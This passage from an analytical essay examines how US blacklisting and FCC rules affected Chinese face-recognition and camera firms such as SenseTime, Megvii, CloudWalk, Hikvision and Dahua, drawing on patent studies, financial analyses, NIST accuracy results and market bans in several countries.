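That price may overstate the company's value, because state-backed funds can have reasons to buy other than the expected return. When the restrictions on selling ended in June 2022, the shares lost nearly half their value in a day. The fall suggests that the flotation price was a poor guide to what investors would pay in an open market, but it doesn't show what the ban cost, since many holders might have wanted to sell anyway.

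The ban also affected the share sale before it took effect. Because of the 60-day delay, Americans could have bought SenseTime shares until 8 February 2022, more than five weeks after trading began. But they would have had to sell them within the year, so few had much reason to buy.

Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk had no publicly traded shares when the Treasury named them, so the ban initially had no trades to stop. Its main effect on them was to make going public less attractive. SenseTime said that the absence of American investors could make it harder to raise capital later and reduce trading in its shares (Reuters' *SenseTime relaunches $767m Hong Kong IPO* (2021)). Any such cost is hard to measure because nobody knows what terms American investors would have offered.

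### Companies that were already losing money

The Chinese business magazine Caixin examined the prospectuses of SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk and found that the companies spent an average of 1.85 yuan for every yuan they earned. Biometric Update, which reports the analysis, adds that the four relied heavily on government contracts, faced more regulation from Beijing and hoped to cut labour costs sharply.

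These problems would have hurt the companies even without sanctions. Four firms selling similar software to the same police forces and city governments had to compete on price, particularly once several products were accurate enough for the job. They also competed with camera makers that could include recognition software with their equipment. Local governments had pandemic bills to pay and, from 2021, earned less from land sales, so they had less to spend on new systems.

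The two explanations overlap, however. A company that spends 1.85 yuan to earn one must cover the other 0.85 from investors or savings, so it suffers more than a profitable company when investors become nervous. iFlytek was reporting healthy profit growth when the US blacklisted it, and Hikvision and Dahua were also profitable. All three were already publicly traded in China and could pay for research out of their earnings. The Entity List restrictions therefore threatened the finances of the face-recognition start-ups more than those of the camera makers, even though the camera makers needed more American parts.

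Layoffs and departures at Megvii and Yitu are equally hard to attribute to a single cause. Staff who had joined hoping to own valuable shares had less reason to stay once a flotation failed, and managers at a loss-making company had reason to cut jobs whether or not Washington had blacklisted it. The best test would compare these firms with similar start-ups that were not blacklisted, but Washington had blacklisted all four leading start-ups by June 2020.

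Judging by the flotations, "apocalyptic" was too strong, since two of the four start-ups went public after being blacklisted. But Fung's forecast understated the harm to Megvii, which lost its best chance of a Hong Kong flotation within five months of being blacklisted.

### University partners

SenseTime had a research partnership with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Within days of the blacklisting, the university said it would review its relationships with all the newly listed organisations (South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI project under review at MIT*; TechNode (2019)). The listing did not by itself require MIT to end joint work on published research, but the university ended an agreement with iFlytek in early 2020.

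Researchers could still meet and publish elsewhere. At a leading computer-vision conference in Seoul, held within weeks of the listings, a third of the accepted papers came from China and nearly half had a Chinese first author, according to The China Project. The blacklisted firms could read the same papers as everyone else, but they stood to lose closer collaboration, in which people share methods and know-how that never appear in a paper. Patents offer one way to measure this collaboration because they name their inventors.

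### Patents before and after blacklisting

The most detailed study of the question, the World Bank's *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola et al., 2024), compares Chinese companies added to the Entity List between 2013 and 2019 with similar companies that were not. It uses PATSTAT, a worldwide patent database, and counts each invention once, even if the company sought patents for it in several countries.

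Before the list's great expansion in 2018, the companies that ended up on it filed an average of 81 patents a year, against 14 for other Chinese companies in the data, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Cao and colleagues therefore matched each blacklisted company with others in its sector that had a similar patent history, then weighted the matches so that the two groups had nearly the same averages. In the resulting sample, the blacklisted companies had filed about 31 patents a year before their listing and the comparison group 28, and the two groups had been following similar trends.

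The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that blacklisted companies filed 100 patents a year before the listing and 108 afterwards, while the matched companies went from 100 to 120 over the same period. Without the listing, the blacklisted companies would probably have reached 120 too, so they are 10% short. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the listing. Similar trends beforehand make the assumption more believable but can't prove it.

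Cao and colleagues made the comparison in natural logarithms, which turn proportional changes into differences and so allow large and small companies to be compared. In simplified form, their equation is:

ln(patents + 1) = β × (blacklisted and after listing) + company effect + sector-and-year effect + controls

The company effect allows for each firm's usual level of patenting, and the sector-and-year effect for whatever happened to its whole industry that year. The coefficient β is what remains for the listing to explain. For all patents it was −0.104. Reversing the logarithm gives e^−0.104 = 0.901, so the blacklisted companies filed about 90.1% of the expected number, a fall of 9.9%. (Adding one to the count keeps years without patents in the data, but it makes the percentage approximate, especially for companies that file very few.)

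The researchers then weighted each patent by how often later patents cited it within three years, relative to similar patents. The coefficient became −0.151, which is a fall of 14.0% (e^−0.151 = 0.860). Blacklisted companies therefore produced fewer patents, and those patents seem to have mattered less to other inventors.

| Patents counted | Coefficient | Change | Quality-adjusted coefficient | Change |
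|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.104 | −9.9% | −0.151 | −14.0% |
| Filed at the US, European or world patent office | −0.171 | −15.7% | −0.193 | −17.6% |
| Filed in the US, Europe and Japan | −0.077 | −7.4% | −0.092 | −8.8% |
| High-technology fields | −0.036 | −3.5% (not significant) | −0.102 | −9.7% (weakly significant) |

The evidence that patents fell overall is more reliable than the estimate of how much they fell. When Cao and colleagues used a newer method that keeps already blacklisted companies out of the comparison group, the coefficient for all patents was −0.275, a fall of 24%, with a margin of error from about 6% to 38%. The result for high-technology patents, which matters most for AI, is even less stable. The count barely changed under the first method and fell by about 21% under the second.

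### The importance of American co-inventors

The decline came entirely from companies that had worked with American inventors before their listing, whose patents fell by about 19%. Blacklisted companies without such ties filed more patents than expected, mainly because more of them filed something in a given year. The listing made no clear difference to those already filing that year. In a revised version of *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025) soften "entirely" to "primarily".

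After companies were blacklisted, their patents also had fewer American co-inventors, with an average drop of 0.115 per patent, or roughly one for every nine patents. The number of European co-inventors fell by about a third as much, and the number from Japan, South Korea and the other advanced Asian economies did not clearly change. This fits the explanation that blacklisted companies lost know-how when American partners withdrew.

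But companies with American co-inventors probably differed from the rest in other ways, such as selling more abroad or using more American equipment. The China Initiative, which the US Justice Department began in 2018 to prosecute economic espionage, also affected them at about the same time by making joint research harder in general. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) found in *Scientific Isolation?* that the initiative lowered the quality of publications by Chinese scientists who had worked with Americans, compared with those who had worked with Europeans. Some of the damage that Cao and colleagues attribute to the Entity List may therefore come from the China Initiative.

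Among the top tenth of innovators in each industry, overall patenting barely fell, although filings at foreign and international offices still dropped by about 8%. Hikvision very likely belongs to this group, and SenseTime may well too. But SenseTime also had American research partners, so the two findings point in opposite directions for it, and an average over all industries doesn't show which mattered more.

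The sanctions also affected companies that the US had not blacklisted. Chinese firms working in the same technical fields as prominent blacklisted ones filed about 7% fewer patents than expected. Patenting rose modestly in upstream fields, whose inventions the affected fields draw on. If affected fields accounted for a tenth of all citations to an upstream field, companies in that field filed about 5% more patents than they would have with no such link. (The study's conclusion attributes this gain to downstream fields, but its results show it upstream.) Upstream patenting probably rose because blacklisted companies needed Chinese replacements for American technology, which gave their suppliers more reason to invent.

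American companies in the affected fields showed no change overall. Those that had worked with Chinese inventors did worse than the others and ended slightly below where they would otherwise have been, so losing the collaboration hurt both sides.

### How far the result applies to surveillance firms

The study covers all industries, from aerospace to telecoms, and doesn't report separate results for face recognition or AI. It also has little data from after the Xinjiang listings. Patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, so a database from spring 2022 is complete only to about autumn 2020. That leaves roughly one year of data for a company blacklisted in October 2019, and much of the research behind that year's patents would have begun before the listing.

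Patents are also an imperfect measure of technical capability. A software company can keep a better algorithm secret, and a Chinese company can file a weak patent to collect a subsidy. A company also has little reason to patent an invention in a country where it can't sell. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) estimates that American technology restrictions reduced Chinese applications at the US patent office by 9% to 40%, and suggests that a shrinking American market reduced the incentive to innovate and file. Part of the 15.7% fall in foreign and international filings could have the same cause. Independent accuracy tests measure the firms' face-recognition software more directly.

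### Later studies find more patents

Several studies since then have found that blacklisted companies file more patents. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* (2025), which covers 2,891 manufacturers traded on China's stock exchanges between 2015 and 2023, found the largest increase, about 28%. The share of applications that the Chinese patent office granted within 18 months, which the study uses as a sign of quality, fell by nearly four percentage points from an average of around 9%.

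That sign of quality is imperfect because Chinese officials speed up applications in fields they favour. The decline was concentrated in fields outside the government's industrial policy, so it may partly reflect official priorities. Still, Cao and colleagues, who measured quality by citations, also found that it fell.

Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, also found more patents, along with higher research spending, among publicly traded companies from 2017 to 2022. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, compared matched companies over nearly the same years and found no increase in research spending. If Hayakawa and Yang are right, companies gained at least some of the additional patents by filing more applications for the same amount of research.

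The choice of patent office explains little of the disagreement over quantity. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* counts only Chinese filings, but these also make up nearly all the patents of the blacklisted companies in the World Bank data. The mix of companies may explain more. For example, the newer study treats as blacklisted 14 publicly traded companies belonging to the state aircraft maker AVIC, and a Chinese military supplier is unlikely to have had many American co-inventors to lose. Cao and colleagues found more patents among blacklisted companies without American ties, so both results could be correct for their own samples. The newer studies also cover later years, when Beijing was pressing companies harder to replace American technology.

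Studies agree more about suppliers. In an early draft from Peking University, *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025) traced the companies that sold parts to blacklisted firms. Around the day a firm was blacklisted, the share prices of its American suppliers fell and those of its Chinese suppliers rose. The Chinese suppliers later became more profitable and filed more patents, while the American ones lost revenue and produced less valuable patents. This is stronger evidence of substitution than citations between technical fields, because it is based on actual relationships between customers and suppliers.

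Only one of these studies looks at AI companies alone. In *Does U.S. Entity List impel Chinese AI enterprises to exploratory innovation?*, Liu and Wen (2025) examined 168 Chinese AI companies on the Entity List. Companies better able to draw on Chinese universities tended to explore new technical directions more, while those that relied on Western patents tended to do so less. Because every company in the sample was listed, the results show how listed companies differed from one another but not how the listing affected them, and no causal estimate yet exists for AI companies alone.

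### Smaller companies that stayed solvent

The best evidence on finances comes from Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), who work at MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* applies difference-in-differences to the accounts of 149 blacklisted companies and estimates that listing reduced revenue by 58%, staff by 33% and total assets by 36%. Cash holdings roughly halved. Solvency did not change measurably, which suggests that the companies shrank without coming close to bankruptcy.

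Revenue was 35% below the expected level after one year and 82% below after five, though the five-year figure covers only companies listed before 2020. Computer and electronics firms lost revenue fastest. An export ban restricts what a company can buy, but Albertson and colleagues suggest that sales fell so far because products became worse without American parts, customers saw the listing as a warning, or companies could no longer fill their orders.

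These estimates are much worse than Fung's forecast, but they may not describe the surveillance firms well. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese entries on the list had enough data. Each needed at least three years of accounts after listing, so the sample leaves out companies that closed quickly. The researchers also cannot see whether a blacklisted company moved business to a new affiliate. If it did, its accounts would show lost revenue even though the group had kept its customers. This could easily happen at SenseTime, which has one listed subsidiary inside a much larger group.

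The average company in the sample was also much smaller than Hikvision, with about 640 employees and annual revenue of 700 million yuan (roughly $100 million) before listing. Hikvision had tens of thousands of employees, its own profits to invest and more power over its suppliers. The sample average may therefore be a better guide to what happened to the lesser-known companies on the list than to what happened to Hikvision.

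## Face-recognition accuracy before and after the blacklisting

Patents and revenue are indirect signs of technical strength. A police force choosing software wants to know how often it finds the right person, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes good data on this. NIST tests face-recognition algorithms from around the world and reports each developer's error rates. It kept testing the blacklisted firms' algorithms after October 2019.

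SenseTime's results, the most complete of any company's, show no loss of accuracy, and CloudWalk reached the top of the rankings after the United States blacklisted it. There are far fewer results for Yitu, Megvii and Hikvision, which submitted nothing new for more than two years.

### How NIST scores a search

Developers from any country can enter NIST's test for free. They send NIST a compiled program, which NIST runs without seeing the source code. They never see the mugshots used in the main test, so they cannot train on them. The test runs all year, and under the rules in NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), each developer may submit a new algorithm every four months.

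The main test of one-to-many identification uses mugshots that American police took between 2002 and 2017. NIST loads photographs of up to 12 million people into a gallery and searches it with other photographs. In about 155,000 of the searches the person is in the gallery, and in about 331,000 the person is not. NIST measures two kinds of error:

- The false negative identification rate, or miss rate, is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right person with a similarity score above the threshold.
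- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return at least one person above the threshold.

A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but more misses, so NIST adjusts each algorithm's threshold until they all have the same false positive rate. At its strict setting, one in every 1,000 searches for someone who isn't in the gallery produces a false positive. At this setting, with 12 million people in the gallery, SenseTime's December 2019 algorithm had a miss rate of 4.77%, or about 48 misses in every 1,000 searches for people who were in the gallery.

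This setting is demanding because each search involves 12 million comparisons. Suppose an algorithm compares the new photograph with each stored one separately and wrongly matches two strangers with probability f. For a gallery of N people, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is then:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − f)^N ≈ N × f

For the rate to be 0.001 with 12 million people, f must be about one in 12 billion. A phone lock that accepts one stranger in a million has a false-match rate 12,000 times as high.

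Detectives can often use a much lower threshold because an officer can review a list of candidates. NIST measures this use by setting the threshold to zero and checking whether the right person comes first on the list. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), published a month before the blacklisting, Yitu's newest algorithm missed 0.55% of people by this measure and about twenty times as many, 11.1%, at the strict setting.

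### Results up to March 2021

The September 2019 report covered algorithms that developers submitted in 2018. At the strict setting with 12 million people, NEC of Japan missed 5.8%, Yitu 11.1% and Microsoft 15.6%. Yitu had come first in NIST's separate one-to-one test two years running, with Megvii fifth in the second year, according to Biometric Update's *YITU takes top spot on NIST Facial Recognition Vendor Test leaderboard*.

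NIST's next one-to-many report, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2020), appeared in February 2020, four months after the blacklisting. It gives results for old and new algorithms on the same photographs, so they are directly comparable. The table shows the miss rate of each developer's best algorithm from each period, at the strict setting with 12 million people. Paravision is American and Idemia is French.

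| Developer | Blacklisted in 2019 | October 2018 | June 2019 | December 2019 or January 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenseTime | Yes | 12.9% | 6.8% | 4.8% |
| Dahua | Yes | 19.1% | No entry | 11.8% |
| Yitu | Yes | 11.1% | No entry | No entry |
| Hikvision | Yes | 21.6% | No entry | No entry |
| Megvii | Yes | 27.6% | No entry | No entry |
| NEC | No | 5.8% | No entry | No entry |
| Paravision | No | 16.5% | 12.8% | 10.6% |
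| Idemia | No | 19.5% | No entry | 14.3% |

The newest entries from SenseTime and Dahua both date from 2 December 2019, less than eight weeks after the blacklisting. SenseTime's had the lowest miss rate of any algorithm in this test, ahead of NEC's. The two companies had presumably done most of the work before October, so these results mainly show how good their algorithms were when the sanctions began. The results are a better baseline than those in the September 2019 report, which tested algorithms that were already about a year old.

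Yitu, Hikvision and Megvii had submitted nothing since October 2018, a year before the blacklisting. The blacklisting can't have caused them to stop, but it may have given them a reason to stay away longer.

Their old entries also make their rankings misleading. Hikvision's algorithm ranked 68th and Megvii's 90th. Dahua's algorithm from the same month ranked 53rd, but its newer one ranked 13th. A developer that stops submitting falls in the rankings as others improve, even if its unpublished software is improving just as fast.

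*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) gives the first results for algorithms developed mostly under sanctions. SenseTime had submitted new algorithms in August and December 2020, and Dahua one in November. At the strict setting with 12 million people, SenseTime's August algorithm and NEC's 2018 algorithm were the two most accurate, missing between 3% and 5%. The other leading algorithms in the comparison missed more than 8%.

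Part of the apparent improvement since the previous report came from cleaner data. In March 2020 NIST removed unsuitable images, such as side views and tattoos of faces, which lowered every developer's miss rate. SenseTime's progress is therefore easier to judge from a different test in the 2021 report, in which Grother and colleagues ran old and new algorithms on the same photographs, with a gallery of about 3.07 million people. The table gives miss rates at the strict setting for photographs taken no more than two years apart.

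| Developer | Blacklisted in 2019 | Earlier algorithm | Later algorithm | Change in misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenseTime | Yes | 0.46% (December 2019) | 0.36% (August 2020) | −22% |
| Dahua | Yes | 1.69% (December 2019) | 1.60% (November 2020) | −5% |
| Paravision | No | 0.57% (December 2019) | 0.57% (February 2021) | None |
| PixelAll | No | 2.48% (November 2019) | 2.11% (July 2020) | −15% |
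| Innovatrics | No | 3.43% (September 2019) | 2.60% (October 2020) | −24% |
| Rank One | No | 2.42% (November 2019) | 1.77% (November 2020) | −27% |
| VisionLabs | No | 1.43% (June 2019) | 0.65% (August 2020) | −55% |

SenseTime's misses fell by about as much as those of Innovatrics and Rank One, even though it started from a much lower error rate, where further gains are usually harder. Its August 2020 algorithm also needed half as much storage per face as its predecessor and processed a photograph in 0.69 seconds instead of 0.91.

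The sanctions could explain Dahua's small improvement, since four of the five other developers improved more. But Paravision, which faced no such restrictions, did not improve at all. With the threshold set to zero, Dahua's miss rate fell by about a quarter, from 0.35% to 0.26%. With only two blacklisted firms to compare, a moderate slowdown could easily go undetected.

SenseTime's December 2020 algorithm was no more accurate than its August version on recent photographs. When the two photographs being compared were taken 14 to 18 years apart, the December version missed 4.9% of people, while the August version missed 2.3%.

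Yitu had still submitted nothing new by March 2021, but its 2018 algorithm missed 1.24% in the same test. That was better than Dahua's latest entry and Idemia's January 2020 algorithm, which missed 2.02%.

### The rankings from 2022 to 2026

CloudWalk had no entry under its own name in the March 2021 report. By April 2022, almost two years after its blacklisting, it and SenseTime led the one-to-many rankings, followed by Paravision and Idemia. Biometric Update's *Top performing developers steady in updated NIST facial recognition 1:N test results* adds that these four developers had the lowest error rates in all but one category, which NEC led.

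In February 2023, CloudWalk led four categories of NIST's face-recognition test and SenseTime led two, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. CloudWalk's four included searches of visa photographs using pictures from airport border lanes and self-service kiosks. Idemia led the mugshot test with 12 million people, correctly matching 99.88%, a miss rate of 0.12%. This is comparable with the 2021 miss rates of 3% to 5% only if NIST measured both at the same false-alarm setting.

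Megvii had returned by July 2023 and ranked among the top 22 vendors. Biometric Update's *Newer algorithms join incumbent facial recognition developers among accuracy leaders* again names CloudWalk, SenseTime, NEC and Idemia among the top developers. It also reports Paravision's observation that NIST sorts its leaderboard mainly by the test using border-lane photographs. A developer's overall rank therefore depends heavily on one type of image.

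The top rankings changed little in NIST's July 2024 report, according to Biometric Update's *NIST facial recognition evaluations showcase accuracy gains, new developers*. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives NEC's miss rate as 0.15% and lists SenseTime among the best performers. In October 2024, five years after the first blacklisting, CloudWalk, Megvii and SenseTime were still among the leaders.

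Other developers then became more prominent. By July 2025, QazSmartVision of Kazakhstan led several categories. In March 2026, it was among the most accurate developers in the one-to-one test, along with CloudWalk, STCon, Viante, Paravision and Innovatrics (Biometric Update, *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*).

A company that does well in either the one-to-one or the one-to-many test may not do well in the other. SenseTime submitted its leading one-to-many algorithm in August 2020, but that month it was outside the top ten in the one-to-one test, while Dahua was in the top five (Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*). CloudWalk's one-to-one result in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence of how well its software searches a large database.

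In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm had achieved top performance in NIST's latest one-to-many results. *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (SecurityWorldMarket, 2026) reports that the company ranks itself first in most scenarios and in every type of mugshot search. SenseTime led some of the mugshot categories in 2023, so if IDEMIA's claim is correct, it has overtaken SenseTime in them.

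That doesn't necessarily mean SenseTime's technology has fallen behind. The company may have stopped submitting new algorithms, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart without the dates of its latest entries. Losing first place after seven years wouldn't clearly be a result of the sanctions either. NEC, which was never blacklisted, had the most accurate algorithm in 2019 but led only one category in April 2022.

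### An American agency testing blacklisted companies

The Commerce Department runs both NIST and the Entity List. It added SenseTime and Dahua to the list in October 2019, and NIST accepted new algorithms from both companies that December.

The two policies don't obviously conflict legally. The Entity List restricts what others may supply to a company, while in these tests the company supplies software to NIST. In return, it gets results that NIST publishes for everyone.

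Even so, the tests give the firms a free, credible measurement to show customers, and during the 2018 rounds NIST also gave developers technical feedback. A bill introduced in Congress in 2019 would have excluded such companies. It evidently never took effect, because SenseTime and CloudWalk still appeared in the results years later.

I think keeping the blacklisted firms in the tests was the better choice. Excluding them would have denied them some publicity, but it would also have deprived the US government of its best independent evidence of whether its sanctions were affecting their technology. The firms probably gained little from being included, since customers in China could run their own tests.

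### From "still accurate" to "the sanctions failed"

If the sanctions were meant to stop China's best face-recognition companies from producing world-class algorithms, they had failed by 2022, and the results to October 2024 do not change that conclusion. But it is harder to tell from these scores whether the sanctions slowed the companies down, or whether similar sanctions would fail against a different technology.

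Entry is voluntary, and a company that has fallen behind can avoid embarrassment by submitting nothing, so the results over-represent companies that are doing well. Yitu went from first place in the one-to-one test to submitting no new one-to-many algorithm between October 2018 and March 2021. Its research may have suffered, or it may have decided that an American test no longer helped it sell software. The scores don't show which. The entries are also laboratory prototypes, which may be better than the products that police use.

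Leading algorithms are also close to the highest accuracy possible on the easier tests. When Grother and colleagues reviewed 600 of these algorithms' missed matches in the original mugshot data, about 15% were photographs of two different people wrongly labelled as the same person. Another 30% involved tattoos of faces. No algorithm could have matched these pairs correctly, so even a perfect one would have missed about 0.18% of people.

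NIST later removed many of these images, but in March 2021 the leading developers were still nearly indistinguishable on the easiest searches. In the test with 3.07 million people, a zero threshold and recent photographs, the best algorithms from the top eight developers had miss rates between 0.15% and 0.26%, so a company could lose a year of research and still score very well.

The ceiling matters less at the strict setting with 12 million people, because most leading algorithms still missed more than 8% there in 2021. SenseTime was one of the two best at that setting too, so its strong results weren't simply due to an easy test.

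Another reason for caution is that the sanctions never cut off some of the most important inputs to face recognition. NIST attributes the large gains in accuracy since 2013 to deep convolutional neural networks, a kind of neural network suited to images. Researchers had published many of the main designs, so the export ban did not cover them. Chinese companies also had plenty of photographs to train on.

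Training the algorithms took relatively few graphics processors, and the firms still had ways of getting them. The finished software could run without them, and NIST tested it on ordinary Intel server chips from about 2016. SenseTime's success is therefore weak evidence about export controls on technologies that need much more computing power or depend on methods that companies keep secret.

The test photographs are also much clearer than most surveillance footage. Police took the mugshots at close range, usually with the person facing the camera. In 2019 NIST also tested "wild" photographs, which came from news coverage and amateur photographers. The table shows miss rates at a threshold that allowed a false alarm in one search out of 100, ten times the rate at the strict setting.

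| Algorithm | Mugshots | Webcam pictures | "Wild" photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yitu | 0.7% | 1.7% | 30.6% |
| NEC | 0.4% | 1.3% | 38.0% |
| Microsoft | 1.2% | 4.1% | 34.4% |
| Idemia | 2.8% | 10.2% | 34.0% |

NEC was the most accurate of the four on mugshots and the least accurate on wild photographs. In 2021, Grother and colleagues found a similar problem with pictures from self-service kiosks. Even the more accurate algorithms often missed more than 20% of people because faces were partly out of the frame or tilted downwards. These one-to-many tests do not include video. A camera above a street may capture many frames of the same person, which helps, but the faces are often small, blurred or turned away.

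The mugshot rankings could therefore overstate or understate how useful a firm's software is to police. Grother and colleagues found that Megvii ranked higher on webcam pictures than on mugshots, and suggested that its algorithm might be designed for less controlled conditions. Such an algorithm would suit surveillance better than Megvii's 90th place on mugshots implies.

The NIST tests also leave out the capability at the centre of the American accusations. They measure whether an algorithm can find a particular person, whereas the Treasury accused SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu of developing software to recognise people as Uyghur. A company could do well at one task and badly at the other, so the scores would not show whether the firms abandoned or improved their ethnicity recognition after 2019.

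Finally, the scores don't measure the resources the firms used to remain accurate. SenseTime could have kept its position by moving its best researchers and processors to face recognition and neglecting other products. The fall in patenting among blacklisted companies with American research partners is consistent with that explanation, but also with many others. Testing it would require knowing how much SenseTime spent on each algorithm, and how many people worked on it, before and after October 2019.

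## Sales abroad and at home after the blacklisting

Several American measures target the firms' customers instead of their suppliers, so a company can lose sales even if it keeps its technical lead. Losing access to a certain chip affects every Hikvision camera that needs it, wherever the camera is sold, whereas if the United States closes its market, Hikvision loses its American sales but can still offer the same cameras elsewhere.

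Closing a market is in some ways easier for a government than controlling exports. It doesn't require a choke point, a stage of production with so few suppliers that they can deny a product to a buyer, because a country can refuse a camera no matter who made its chips. Regulators and customs officers can also enforce the ban at home, whereas officials enforcing an export control have to track goods through foreign middlemen. But the company loses at most what it earned in that market, unless other governments copy the ban or private buyers elsewhere take it as a warning. Any effect on its technology comes later, if lower profits force it to spend less on research.

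### How the United States closed its market

Section 889 first banned federal purchases of Hikvision and Dahua equipment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then added the two firms to its Covered List, which barred the use of FCC subsidies to buy their equipment for the listed purposes. Neither restriction stopped shops or warehouses from buying Hikvision cameras. Small and medium-sized businesses used the two firms' cameras to secure their premises, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Hikvision USA, Inc. v. FCC* (2024), a federal appeals court ruling.

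The FCC regulates devices that emit radio energy, including cameras, and manufacturers generally need its authorisation before selling them. In November 2021 Congress ordered the agency to stop approving equipment on the Covered List, and the agency adopted rules to do so a year later.

The ban is broader in practice than its wording suggests. The Covered List includes Huawei's equipment for every use, but it includes Hikvision's and Dahua's only when customers use it for public safety, the security of government facilities, the surveillance of critical infrastructure or other national security purposes. In principle, then, the two firms could get a new camera approved for sale to bakeries. But the FCC would not approve new models from either firm until the full Commission had accepted that firm's plan for keeping its products away from the forbidden uses.

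The firms' American subsidiaries challenged the rules in court. In April 2024 the D.C. Circuit rejected their main argument, that their products did not belong on the Covered List. The judges reasoned that Congress knew the products were on the list when it passed the 2021 law, and so had ratified their inclusion.

The court did agree that the FCC had defined "critical infrastructure" too broadly. The agency had included anything "connected to" 16 sectors or 55 national functions. Those sectors include commercial facilities as well as food and agriculture, so a bakery might have counted. The judges struck out the definition and told the FCC to write another.

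This partial victory did the firms little good. The FCC could not assess a compliance plan without a definition, so it approved none, and it did not adopt a new definition until July 2026. Neither firm could get a new model approved for any customer for more than two years after the victory.

The companies could still sell their older models because the 2022 rules left existing approvals in place. Importers could still bring in any model approved before November of that year. Since older security cameras remain useful after newer ones appear, a ban on new models weakens a product range gradually. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the FCC that the old models were often "functionally identical" to the banned ones.

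In October 2025 the FCC gave itself the power to restrict models it had already approved, and it used that power on 26 June 2026. A notice from its Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology (2026) prohibits the import and marketing of previously approved equipment that joined the Covered List in 2024 or earlier. Owners may keep using equipment they already have. The ban was to begin ten days after publication in the Federal Register, because officials feared a longer delay would encourage importers to flood the market.

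American dealers bear part of the cost. One installer told the FCC that all of its revenue came from Hikvision and that it held $28,000 of inventory. Another respondent had $500,000 of Hikvision inventory and relied on the brand for 30% of its revenue. The FCC decided that national security outweighed these losses and refused to exempt spare parts and replacements.

For Hikvision and Dahua, though, the June ban has the same limits as their Covered List entries. A dealer may still import an old Hikvision model for a bakery but not for a police station. Officials also suspended the ban for critical infrastructure until a new definition of that term took effect. Like other end-user controls, the ban depends on where the cameras will be used, which a wholesaler selling to an installer may not know.

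Hikvision has gone back to court over the October 2025 rules, arguing that the FCC has no authority to limit approvals it has already granted. The judges did not seem persuaded at the hearing, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials*.

### Banned parts in other companies' products

Until 2025 a company could put a listed firm's chip into its own device and still get the device approved. The FCC first closed this gap for modular transmitters, the ready-made radio units inside many products. Its order *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), adopted on 22 July, bars approval of any device containing a listed firm's "logic-bearing" hardware if the FCC would have refused the same device from that firm. Logic-bearing hardware means components that process data, such as semiconductors, wireless modules and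 printed circuit boards.

The rule took effect on 13 October, and nine days later the FCC blocked the first two products under it, a wireless video transmitter and a dashboard camera. Both contained chips from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip designer, which advertises built-in face detection, according to *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* (Smalley, 2026). *Covered List Roundup*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, warns that manufacturers have no central list of the companies whose parts trigger the ban.

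This rule connects the two kinds of restriction. When the Entity List cut camera makers off from American processors, HiSilicon was one of the suppliers they could turn to. Now a manufacturer from any country risks losing the American market if it chooses HiSilicon's surveillance chips, so replacing American parts has become riskier for companies that want to sell there. Hikvision and Dahua have less to lose, because they already could not get new models approved.

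The July order may also help the two firms. It supplies the missing definition of critical infrastructure, which now covers only systems "so vital" that losing them would have a debilitating effect on the country. Once the definition is in force, the June ban will extend to critical infrastructure, but the FCC will also be able to consider compliance plans. If the FCC accepted a firm's plan, that firm could again sell new cameras to ordinary American businesses. The law still allows this, though after four years of refusals it seems unlikely to happen soon.

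Enforcement will depend partly on online shops, which must start displaying the FCC's identification number for each certified device. The agency is also considering rules on white labelling, where a company sells another manufacturer's product under its own brand.

### Canada, Britain, Australia and India

Other governments have mostly limited their restrictions to their own buildings. In November 2022 Britain told its departments to stop installing cameras at sensitive sites if the manufacturer was subject to China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges companies to assist the country's intelligence services. Australia began removing Hikvision and Dahua devices from government premises in early 2023, after a senator's audit found more than 900 of them. Neither country stopped private businesses from buying the cameras.

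Canada took the strongest action against a single company when it ordered Hikvision to close its Canadian business in June 2025, after a national security review. Hikvision responded that Canada accounted for less than 0.3% of its revenue, according to DoNews' *海康威视*, a Chinese news page on the company.

Losing one market can matter little to a company. Hikvision's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) puts total revenue at RMB 92.5 billion, so by that figure Canadian sales were at most about RMB 280 million, or $39 million. At the company's average overseas gross margin of 46%, those sales would have earned about RMB 130 million before overheads. Hikvision spent RMB 11.9 billion on research that year, so taking all of that lost profit out of the research budget would have cut it by about 1%.

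India's rule doesn't name any company. Since April 2025, manufacturers of internet-connected cameras have had to submit their hardware, software and source code to government-approved laboratories before selling new models. This resembles an item control, because approval depends on the product. It may still hurt Chinese brands most, since officials can examine their products more closely or take longer over their applications. Hikvision could lose more in India than in Canada. Its Indian factory is one of three overseas plants that supply foreign customers locally (the others are in Brazil and Britain).

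### Hikvision's growing sales abroad

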